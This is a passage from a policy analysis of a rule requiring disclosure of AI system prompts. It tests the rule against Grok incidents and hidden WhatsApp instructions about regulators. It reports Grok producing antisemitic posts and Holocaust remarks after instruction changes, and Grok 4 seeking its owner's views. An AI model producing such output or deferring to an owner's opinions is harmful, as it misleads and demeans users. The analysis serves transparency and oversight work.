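| Grok, May 2025: "white genocide" | The altered text, even after xAI removed it | Yes, because xAI never released the wording |
| Grok, July 2025: old instructions added by mistake | The full set, within a day | Yes as evidence, but too late to stop the posts |
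| Grok 4, July 2025: searches for Musk's views | Probably nothing relevant | No |
| WhatsApp, October 2026: notes about regulators and privacy law | All 102 hidden blocks | Yes |

For the February instruction, the regulator's records would have been more useful than publication, because the regulator could have used them to check xAI's claim that an employee had acted alone. In May, the published text could have shown whether the unauthorised edit told Grok to be sceptical of mainstream narratives, which is relevant to its remarks about the Holocaust.

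The July instructions were live for 16 hours, so Grok might have stopped using them before the publication deadline. The rule could not have prevented the antisemitic posts, but it would have let outsiders check xAI's explanation against everything the bot received. It would also have made the mistake hard to hide, because 16 hours is about 2.2% of a 30-day month. If the bot's replies were spread evenly over the month, an auditor who checked 300 of them would have had a 99.9% chance of finding an affected reply.

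The rule would not have covered Grok 4's searches, because the model had no known instruction to consult Musk. xAI described the behaviour as a fault, so a published list of deliberate restrictions would probably not have included it either.

The rule would have made the most difference at WhatsApp, where Saltman found the notes only because of a bug. None of the existing proposals would clearly have covered them. The RISE Act is limited to professional use, and H.R. 8094 leaves prompts to the FTC's discretion. The auditors that Lin and colleagues propose would have seen the notes only if WhatsApp had submitted its help pages along with the system prompt.

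Under the draft rule, WhatsApp could not have redacted the line about regulators, because that line limited what users learned about their rights. If the company had known this, it might well have chosen not to write the line. Meta deleted the passages about children from its content standards only after Reuters asked about them, which suggests that it could defend some instructions in private but not in public.
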